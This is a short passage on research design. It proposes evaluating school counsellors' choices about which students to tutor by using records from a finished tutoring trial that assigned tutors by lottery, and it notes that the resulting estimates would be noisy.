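When the students are invented, the researchers decide how they respond to tutoring, and participants may treat the exercise as a puzzle. A more realistic version could use students from a finished trial in which a lottery assigned the tutors, as in Chicago. School counsellors would read the students' earlier records and choose whom to tutor. The researchers could then use the trial's results to compare the counsellors' choices, as Athey and colleagues did with rules for sending reminders. The passes and failures would be real, but only students whose lottery assignment matched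 the counsellor's choice would count, so the estimates would be noisy and the study would need many counsellors.
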